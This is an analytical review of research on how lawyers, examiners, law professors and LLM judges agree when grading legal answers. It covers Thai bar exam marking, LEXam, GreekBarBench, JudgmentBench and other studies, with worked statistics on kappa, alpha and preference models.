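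Even the first judgement wasn't always clear. On one partnership answer, two examiners thought the candidate's conclusion was wrong, while the three closely studied models accepted it.

### An answer worth 1, 7 or 8 points

In the disputed question, a company's shareholders replace its directors. After the company registers the change but before the official gazette publishes it, two of the former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The first half of the question is whether the seller can make the company pay. In the second half, two new directors buy refrigerators from another seller, and the company refuses to accept them.

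The sellers win in both cases. Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code decides the first. It stops a company from avoiding a contract on the ground that its directors lacked authority if the other side acted in good faith.

One candidate got both conclusions right. On the first half, the candidate argued that outsiders could not be presumed to know about an unpublished change and that the law therefore protected the seller. This is close to the reasoning behind section 1023/1, but the candidate did not cite the section.

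| Marked by | Points | View of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | Unusable, because the decisive section is missing |
| Examiner B | 7 | Good, because the section is implied |
| Examiner C | 8 | Good |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | Acceptable |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Acceptable |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Acceptable |

Under the strict reading, an answer that omits the decisive section has no usable reasoning, because that section is the legal reason for the conclusion. The same answer loses a few points under the lenient reading, which treats the candidate as having understood the rule but forgotten its number. Akarajaradwong and colleagues regard both readings as legitimate, since the rules don't specify which to apply.

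The strict mark is harder to defend than they suggest. The rules require examiners to mark each issue separately, and section 1023/1 matters only to the first half of the question. Suppose an examiner gives the first half 1 out of 10 and the second half 7 out of 10. Each half is worth five points, so the total is 0.5 + 3.5 = 4, not 1. Examiner B, who wrote the gold answer to this question, also accepted the omission.

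The other two disputed answers are less clear examples of the same split. On one, Examiner A complained that the candidate had reached the right conclusion "by a wrong route", which is a different objection. On the other, Examiner A gave 2 points, which under the rules means that the conclusion is right and the reasoning somewhat acceptable. The evidence for two coherent readings therefore comes largely from a single answer.

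The published translation of that answer cites only section 66, on a company's purposes, but Examiner A and all three models comment as if the candidate had cited section 1023. Either the translation left out a citation or all four gave the candidate credit for one that wasn't there.

### How 26 models marked the disputed answers

On the three disputed answers, Examiner A gave an average of 1.3 points, Examiner B 6.7 and Examiner C 7.2. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5, and 16 of these averaged between 6 and 8, the range the two lenient examiners used. Three models averaged between 4.5 and 4.9.

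Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3. It gave two of the answers 1 and 0.5 points but the one described above 5.5. Across all 15 answers, its marks correlated only weakly with Examiner A's (0.22), so it is not a reliable substitute for a strict examiner.

Neither a model's size, price nor developer explained whether it marked leniently or strictly. Its own exam performance made no clear difference either. Grok 4.1 Fast, the weakest candidate, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, both marked the disputed answers leniently.

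If each model had been equally likely to follow any of the three examiners, about nine of the 26 would have been strict. But the models are trained on much of the same text and some belong to the same family, so the 26 are far from independent.

Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 among the three closely studied models and 0.36 among the examiners. The gap comes almost entirely from one examiner's marks for three disputed answers to one question. Without those answers, alpha was 0.79 among the models and 0.73 among the examiners, so the gap does not show that the models mark better.

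The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Three examiners are too few to show whether the strict reading is rare in Thailand or whether a larger panel would have split evenly. A trial round before marking might also have removed the disagreement. The finding that models seldom mark strictly has somewhat better support because it held for models from many developers, but it depends on the same three answers.

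### What happens when the average expert chooses the judge

Researchers usually pick a model judge by comparing candidates with a panel of experts and keeping the one that agrees best with the panel. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that this removes any judge that follows the minority. The marks for the three disputed answers show how strongly:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average distance from the panel |
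|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three examiners | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | – |
| A judge that copies Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| A judge that copies Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1.6 |
| A judge that always gives 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

The strict judge ranks last, although it reproduces a qualified examiner's marks exactly. The top-ranked judge gives a compromise mark that no examiner gave to any of these answers. A real candidate would get either a very low mark or a good one, depending on the examiner.

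How strictly judges treat missing citations can change how a benchmark ranks models. Suppose one model usually cites the decisive section and another explains the rule without citing it. A lenient judge would give them similar marks, but a strict one would mark the second much lower. The strict judge's ranking may be more useful to someone who wants to look up the rule. A benchmark could report a score under each standard, but its builders would first have to notice that judges are using two standards, which is hard to see from an average.

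### Why a high correlation can hide different marks

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. To check its model judge, three Swiss legal experts, all co-authors of the paper, marked 50 model-written answers from 0 to 10. Between the experts, the average correlation was 0.70, the weighted kappa was 0.49 and the average gap was 1.95 points.

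These figures look inconsistent, but they measure different things. Suppose two examiners mark three answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Second examiner | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The correlation is 1 because the second examiner's marks rise in step with the first's. Yet the two never give the same mark, and with a pass mark of 5, the first examiner fails an answer that the second passes.

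Weighted kappa takes the gap into account. In the version that Fan and colleagues use, a gap counts by its square, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap for the same answer}}{\text{average squared gap for marks paired at random}}$$

In the example, the squared gap is always 4. Pairing each of the first examiner's marks with each of the second's gives an average squared gap of 84/9, or about 9.33. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 4/9.33, or about 0.57.

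The Swiss experts also agreed more on which answers were better than on how many points each deserved. The pair with the highest correlation, 0.75, had the widest average gap, 2.14 points. Fan and colleagues describe the overall agreement as substantial, but a kappa of 0.49 is moderate by the usual convention.

In *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025), two Greek lawyers marked five models' answers to 87 bar exam questions. They scored each answer separately for its use of the facts, the articles it cited and its analysis, which gave 1,305 pairs of scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that penalises gaps between the two lawyers' scores, averaged 0.74.

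This doesn't prove that Greek lawyers are more consistent than Swiss or Thai ones. Alpha, like kappa, tends to be higher when answers vary a lot in quality, because disagreements between examiners are then small relative to the differences between answers. The Greek test included a model so weak that the researchers replaced it after the first exam session.

A model judge can also agree with lawyers on rankings but not on marks. Chlapanis and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini as their judge because it ranked models much as the lawyers did. It scored 0.86 on a measure of agreement about rankings, and the two lawyers scored 0.85 with each other. If the judge had added a point to every mark, its score would have been the same.

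They then used the judge's marks to compare models with people. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.40 and GPT-4.1 scored 8.32, above the 7.78 that candidate lawyers averaged in the real exams. A judge that marked one point too generously would give both models these scores even if they were worse than the average candidate. Chlapanis and colleagues say the comparison is only illustrative, because the official exam committee marked the candidates. When the two lawyers marked the 2024 exam, all five models tested scored below the candidates' average.

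### The test that LEXam's judge passed

The judge for LEXam takes the lowest of the marks given by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. Fan and colleagues checked it with a procedure from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which is meant to show whether a model can replace a human marker.

The test leaves out one expert and averages the marks of the other two. For each answer, it checks whether the model judge or the left-out expert is closer to that average. It repeats this for the other experts and calculates the share of experts that the judge beats by a statistically significant margin. A judge passes if this share is at least half.

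LEXam's judge was closer to the average mark than the first expert on 36 of the 50 answers, the second on 34 and the third on 37. Fan and colleagues used the strictest version of the test, which gives the model no allowance for being cheaper than a person. They conclude that the judge is a statistically justified replacement for the experts.

But being close to the average is not the same as being right. Applying the comparison to the disputed Thai answer, which Claude Opus 4.6 gave 5.5 points, shows the problem:

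| Examiner left out | Average of the other two | Examiner's distance | Claude's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 point) | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| B (7 points) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| C (8 points) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Claude scores better than all three examiners on this answer with a mark that each of them would reject. A judge scores higher on this test by giving a middle mark when experts disagree, and the test can't distinguish a sensible compromise from a failure to take a position.

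Fan and colleagues found that a fake judge that gave every answer 3 points without reading it was closer to the average than the missing expert was about 51% of the time. It failed the test because it didn't significantly beat any expert. Still, the 71% of comparisons that LEXam's judge won looks less impressive against a baseline of 51% than against zero.

A judge can also pass the test with marks that are too high or too low. GPT-4o passed on its own, beating two of the three experts, even though its marks averaged 1.19 points higher than theirs. Taking the lowest of three marks was a sensible way to correct for this. But the researchers tried 12 judges and combinations on the same 50 answers before choosing one, so the result is probably a little optimistic. A fresh set of answers would have been a fairer check. The 50 answers also cover 32 areas of law, with only one or two answers for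 most areas, so the test shows very little about how well the judge marks answers on tax law.

Results may not carry over between answers written by people and answers written by models. Nagl and colleagues ran the same test on German case solutions, using a single expert as the reference. Their judge passed the test on solutions written by people but failed it on those written by models, which are the ones a benchmark has to mark. LEXam's experts instead noticed that model judges matched their marks less well when people had written the answers. The German reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

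A newer procedure, *AltRA-Test* (2026), tests whether a panel still agrees as well after a model replaces one of its members. On real data, models passed in about half of the cases. This is a useful check that a judge picks up what experts have in common, but it doesn't protect a minority reading, because it favors replacing the examiner who disagrees with the others. In the Thai study, replacing any one examiner with Claude raised the panel's alpha from 0.36, to 0.39 without Examiner B, 0.44 without Examiner C and 0.72 without Examiner A.

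### Filling the gap in the rules

More detailed marking instructions can prevent some of these disagreements. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, broke Korean court judgments into separate legal issues. Two groups of lawyers then marked 44 model answers, deciding whether each answer raised each issue and reached the court's conclusion on it. Their alpha was 0.87. Agreement was high partly because half of the points depend on whether the answer predicts the court's final order, which is easy to check.

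Models benefit less from such instructions. The GPT and Gemini judges reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the Korean lawyers. Lee and colleagues found that a Gemini judge scored more generously than the lawyers because it accepted legal concepts that only resembled the right ones. In the Greek test, the lawyers highlighted the passages of each gold answer that mattered for each score. This raised GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with them from 0.72 to 0.86, but lowered the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's from 0.54 to 0.37.

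*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, argues that agreeing with people isn't enough and that a grader must also apply a stated standard and justify the result. The Thai rules have no standard for an answer that explains the decisive section without citing it. Adding a sentence to the rules could supply one, for example by capping the mark for that issue at 6. Examiners would then probably agree much more closely, and a model judge could follow the same instruction. Whoever sets the cap would have to decide whether the exam is meant to test only whether candidates understand the law or also whether they can cite it.

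## Practising lawyers and law professors as judges of quality

A lawyer reviewing a colleague's memo usually has to judge its quality without the kind of reference answer that examiners can use to mark an essay. Researchers collect such judgements either as rubric scores or as preferences between two answers.

### Thirty tasks and three levels of quality

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scores with preferences on 30 tasks from commercial legal work. One task is to give counterarguments to an opponent's brief, and another is to identify the form a company must file when somebody contests its proposal to shareholders. Fifty-one US lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

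To see which method works better, the researchers needed answers whose quality ranking they already knew. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write each answer at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level in six respects, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or chose the better answer in each possible pair.

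The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. As a group, they used both methods on the same tasks, but no individual lawyer used both on one task. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), an edited transcript of a talk by Russell Yang, slightly overstates the overlap when it introduces the data as coming from the same experts on the same items.

| | Rubric | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 54% | 67% |
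| Pairs of levels in the right order after pooling | 57% | 91% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

Pooling means combining all the lawyers' judgements on a task. For rubrics, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores at each level. For preferences, they used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each level a strength $\theta$ and chooses the strengths that best fit the lawyers' votes:

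$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

If A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B, for example, its strength is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

The two correlations make the difference between the methods look larger than it is for a single judgement. Each pair of levels received about 17 preferences per task. If each preference is right 67% of the time and they are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. At 54%, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. Yang pointed out in the talk that even lawyers who were right 51% of the time would reach a correlation of 1 if there were enough of them. For a firm that asks one lawyer to review one pair of answers, the 67% and 54% are the relevant figures.

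### Were the "excellent" answers better?

The levels are instructions to a model, and nobody independently confirmed that the answers followed them. GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and a partner at a large law firm found the differences plausible. But the excellent answers were also longer, and always choosing the longer answer would have identified the higher level in 99.3% of the pairs.

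Yang and colleagues tested how much length mattered by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs of answers again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer. The lawyers then chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

Suppose that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ is the effect of everything else, then

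$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives an $L$ of 0.133 and a $Q$ of 0.070, so lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time if length favoured neither side. That figure is close to the 54% for rubrics, though nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Some of the length effect may be real quality, since a longer memo can cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have improved as they got longer.

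The results by experience are another reason to doubt that the levels measure quality well. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice preferred the higher level 74% of the time, but those with at least 20 years did so only 56% of the time. If the levels did measure quality well, the most experienced lawyers would be among the worst judges of it. More likely, they value something the prompt didn't vary, such as brevity, although there were only seven lawyers in this group.

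Experts at Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, wrote the rubrics to check for particular content, so the rubrics may also have missed differences in reasoning. For example, the rubric for a deposition transcript gives points for specific phrases, and two answers that contain them get the same points even if one reasons better. About three quarters of all comparisons on single criteria were ties.

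This is an advantage for the question about the filing form, whose rubric has only two criteria. Nuance does not improve an answer that gives the wrong form, deposit deadline or tax rate, so the result is a weak argument for replacing rubrics in tests of such questions.

GPT-5.4's rubric scores show how a longer answer can lose marks. On average, it gave the excellent answers 10.3 points for required content and the intermediate ones 9.4. It then deducted 3.0 points from the excellent answers and 1.9 from the intermediate ones, so the excellent answers scored slightly lower overall, at 7.3 points compared with 7.5. If those deductions were justified, the longer answers contained more faults and should not have ranked first. The lawyers' deductions made little difference to their rankings.

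### Agreement, cost and commercial interests

*JudgmentBench* can't show whether lawyers agree more when they compare answers than when they score them. Each task had 50 versions of the answer at every level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text. This happened 206 times under the rubric method, with moderate agreement of 0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It happened only three times under the preference method, which is too few to compare agreement between the methods.

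Yang and colleagues therefore checked whether lawyers preferred the same level when they saw different versions. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, and two lawyers matched each other 55.3% of the time. Two people who each had an independent 67% chance of picking the higher level would match about as often:

$$0.669^2 + 0.331^2 \approx 0.557$$

The lawyers tended to prefer the higher level, but beyond that they showed no sign of agreeing on which tasks had a clear winner. Repeating the study with three or four versions per level instead of 50 would measure agreement much better.

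Choosing between two answers took about 40% as long as scoring one answer against a rubric. Ranking three answers by preference requires comparing three pairs, which would take about 6 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for three rubric scores. Ten answers make 45 pairs, which would take 86 minutes, compared with 47 minutes for ten rubric scores. A test builder could avoid much of this extra work by using a Bradley-Terry model, which can produce a ranking from only some of the pairs. But a preference doesn't show a developer what was wrong with the losing answer, which a rubric score can.

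Snorkel AI, which supplies expert-labelled data to AI developers, recruited 40 of the 51 lawyers. It has an interest in cheaper ways of collecting such data, as the talk mentions. Harvey supplied both the tasks and the rubrics, but its interest is unlikely to explain the finding, which reflects poorly on its rubrics. The data are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis or score the answers with better rubrics.

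The other 11 lawyers came from two large firms and worked without pay. Yang and colleagues value the firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and the Snorkel AI lawyers' time at $125 an hour, for a total of $48,500 over 242 hours. These figures imply that the firm lawyers contributed about 21 hours, less than a tenth of the total.

### Sixteen professors and forty questions

In the study of contract law by Salinas and colleagues, the professors also chose between pairs of answers. Sibo Ma and Julian Nyarko co-authored this study and worked on *JudgmentBench* too. The professors wrote the questions, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by somebody else, and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM could consult the casebook that all the professors teach from.

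On average, the models won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the models. As judges, all sixteen professors preferred the models' answers overall to their colleagues'. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers and 12.06% of the professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning. The win rates exclude comparisons between the two models, which are included in the total of 2,918.

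The professors worked under conditions that favoured the models. They were told to answer as they would in office hours, to take no more than three minutes over each answer and to avoid research if they could. The models had a target of about 90 words, the average length of the professors' own sample answers. Longer answers tended to win here too, but length and style together explained only part of the models' lead. The study shows that models write better quick answers than busy professors do, but it didn't compare them with professors who had an hour and a library to research each answer.

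Access to the casebook didn't help NotebookLM, which won only about 40% of its comparisons with plain Gemini, and 42% on questions that the casebook answers. Retrieval made a very large difference in the German and French tests of amended statutes because the models hadn't learned or didn't use the right version. But first-year contract law changes slowly, and Gemini had probably learned most of it already.

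### How far did the professors agree?

Two professors who saw the same pair of answers chose the same one about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about a case or code, 65% on questions about doctrine, and 65% on hypothetical cases. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors share a professional standard, because these rates are higher than the lowest agreement possible given the models' win rate.

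This comparison can't support that conclusion, because under the paper's formulas the agreement can never be lower than the stated minimum, however the professors vote. Both numbers depend only on how many professors saw a pair of answers and how many of them chose the model's. If four professors split two against two, two of the six possible pairs of professors agree, so the agreement is 33%, while the stated minimum is zero. The comparison therefore counts an evenly divided vote as evidence of a shared standard.

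A better baseline is how often two professors would agree if they chose independently but each picked the model as often as professors usually do. On hypothetical cases, Gemini won 74% of the time, so the expected agreement is 62%, just below the observed 65%. On policy questions, the expected agreement is at most 65%, well below the observed 77%. The professors seem to share a standard for explaining the reasons behind a rule, but there is much less evidence that they share one for applying a rule to new facts.

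### From the classroom to a client

Clients mostly pay lawyers to apply rules to new facts. In one of the 40 questions, someone offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race and withdraws the offer when the swimmers are halfway. The usual classroom answer is that the offer can't be withdrawn once they have started. A lawyer whose client had swum the race would first ask whether the written rules allowed the organiser to cancel, which state's law applied and how long the client had to sue. A 90-word answer could explain the principle well without mentioning any of these points.

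The questions were also easier to agree on than many real ones. The professors labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. All of them concern general American contract law, and none depends on one state's version of a rule or on the date of an amendment. Professors didn't have to check an answer's citations before preferring it. "Harmful" meant only that the answer would hinder learning, so an answer that wasn't harmful in this sense could still cost a client money.

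The sample of professors also limits the result. Of the 60 who had recently taught from the casebook, 16 took part. Among those 16, 38% came from the 14 top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of all 60.

### Splitting an answer into points

Lawyers often review a document one statement at a time. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) built a marking tool based on this habit. A language model splits an answer into separate points. A lawyer then labels each point as false, true but irrelevant, or true and relevant, and adds any important point that is missing. The researchers work for Amazon and Robin AI, a legal software company that would save money if its lawyers had fewer answers to check.

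Two lawyers marked 150 answers about contracts, first on a five-point scale and then with the tool. The table shows how often they gave the same score.

| | Five-point scale | Separate points |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 115 of 150 (77%) | 132 of 150 (88%) |
| Relevance | 80 of 150 (53%) | 81 of 150 (54%) |

Some of the gain in agreement on correctness may come from dropping the five-point scale. When neither of two lawyers has found a mistake, one may still give 4 and the other 5, but under the new method an answer without a false point gets full marks. The figures are also not corrected for chance agreement, which matters because most of the answers were right. If each lawyer found nine answers in ten fully correct, they would agree on at least 81% even if they marked at random.

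An example from the paper shows why splitting didn't help with relevance. A customer asks about the payment terms in a contract. The answer says that payment follows an agreed schedule and that invoices are due within 45 days, unless the order form says otherwise. In the sample marking, the first two points are relevant, the exception for the order form is irrelevant, and the answer should also have said that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. Precision and recall are therefore both 2/3, so the relevance score is 0.67.

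Another lawyer might give a score of 1, thinking that the exception matters and that the customer didn't ask about late payment. The two lawyers' scores would differ by a third of the scale, even though they agree about what the contract says.

Points also have to be combined into a verdict, which can bring the disagreement back. In *VADE* (2026), a model judge and two human reviewers, one for finance and one for law, marked 60 answers with 632 separate items. The judge agreed with the reviewers on 96.7% of the items but only 81.7% of whole answers, because an answer passed only if every item did.

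### Three kinds of disagreement

Graders who give an answer different marks may disagree about the law, about what a good answer should include, or only about how to read the marking instructions. For example, two lawyers might disagree in any of these ways when marking an answer to a Seattle tenant who asks when the landlord has to return a deposit.

| The lawyers disagree about | Example | What helps |
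|---|---|---|
| The law | One thinks the deadline is 21 days and the other 30 | Splitting the answer into points and checking each against the statute in force |
| What a good answer includes | Both accept 30 days, but only one expects advice on how to demand the money | Collecting preferences from several lawyers |
| The instructions | The answer leaves out the section number, and the rubric doesn't say what this costs | A clearer rubric and a trial round of marking |

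The Thai examiners' disagreement about an uncited section belongs at least partly in the last row, because one more sentence in the rules could have prevented it. Adding to the rules would not resolve a disagreement between two lawyers about what a deadline is.

Checking the statute resolves a disagreement about the law only if the law is settled. The professors in the contract study labelled each question when they submitted it. Of the 40 questions, they marked seven as depending on a vague standard and three as having no clear rule or precedent. A test builder could use similar labels to decide which questions need a single gold answer and where to give credit for either conclusion if the argument is good.

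Preferences are unsuitable for the first kind of disagreement because they can hide it. A lawyer who picks the clearer of two answers may not have noticed that both give the wrong deadline, and the recorded choice would not show this.

They suit the second kind much better, and a planned benchmark takes this approach. *LegalBench2* argues that most legal tests wrongly treat quality as a matter of right and wrong on which experts agree. Guha, the lead author of the original LegalBench, announced the benchmark in September 2026 in a one-paragraph abstract without results. Several lawyers will compare answers to tasks that range from business deals to legal aid. One aim is to rank the models separately for each lawyer, which would preserve a strict minority view that an average erases.

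Graders' mistakes may be mistaken for differences in taste. If a lawyer prefers an answer that wrongly gives a Seattle tenant 21 days, a personal ranking that favors this answer rewards an error. Graders should therefore check the facts and the law first, and compare only answers that pass. They should also write down their reasons, because two marks alone don't show whether the graders disagreed because of a mistake or a difference in taste.

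### No comparable study of tax advisers

No published study appears to measure how much practising tax advisers agree when grading the same model's answers. The closest is Wind and colleagues' check of German exam answers, in which the three graders seldom gave a statement the same mark. However, they were marking against an examiner's solution, which differs from judging advice to a client.

*TaxPraBen* reports agreement among ten graders, but the graders were eight undergraduates and two graduate students. They also seem to have rated the wording of the test's prompts instead of the models' answers. Nine of the 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench* list tax among their practice areas, but none of its 30 tasks is a tax question.

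This gap makes scores on written tax questions harder to interpret. Strong models all score no higher than about 80% on TaxEval, and nobody knows how many of the rejected answers a second adviser would have accepted. Three advisers could give a rough estimate in a few days by independently marking 100 of those answers without first seeing the gold answers.
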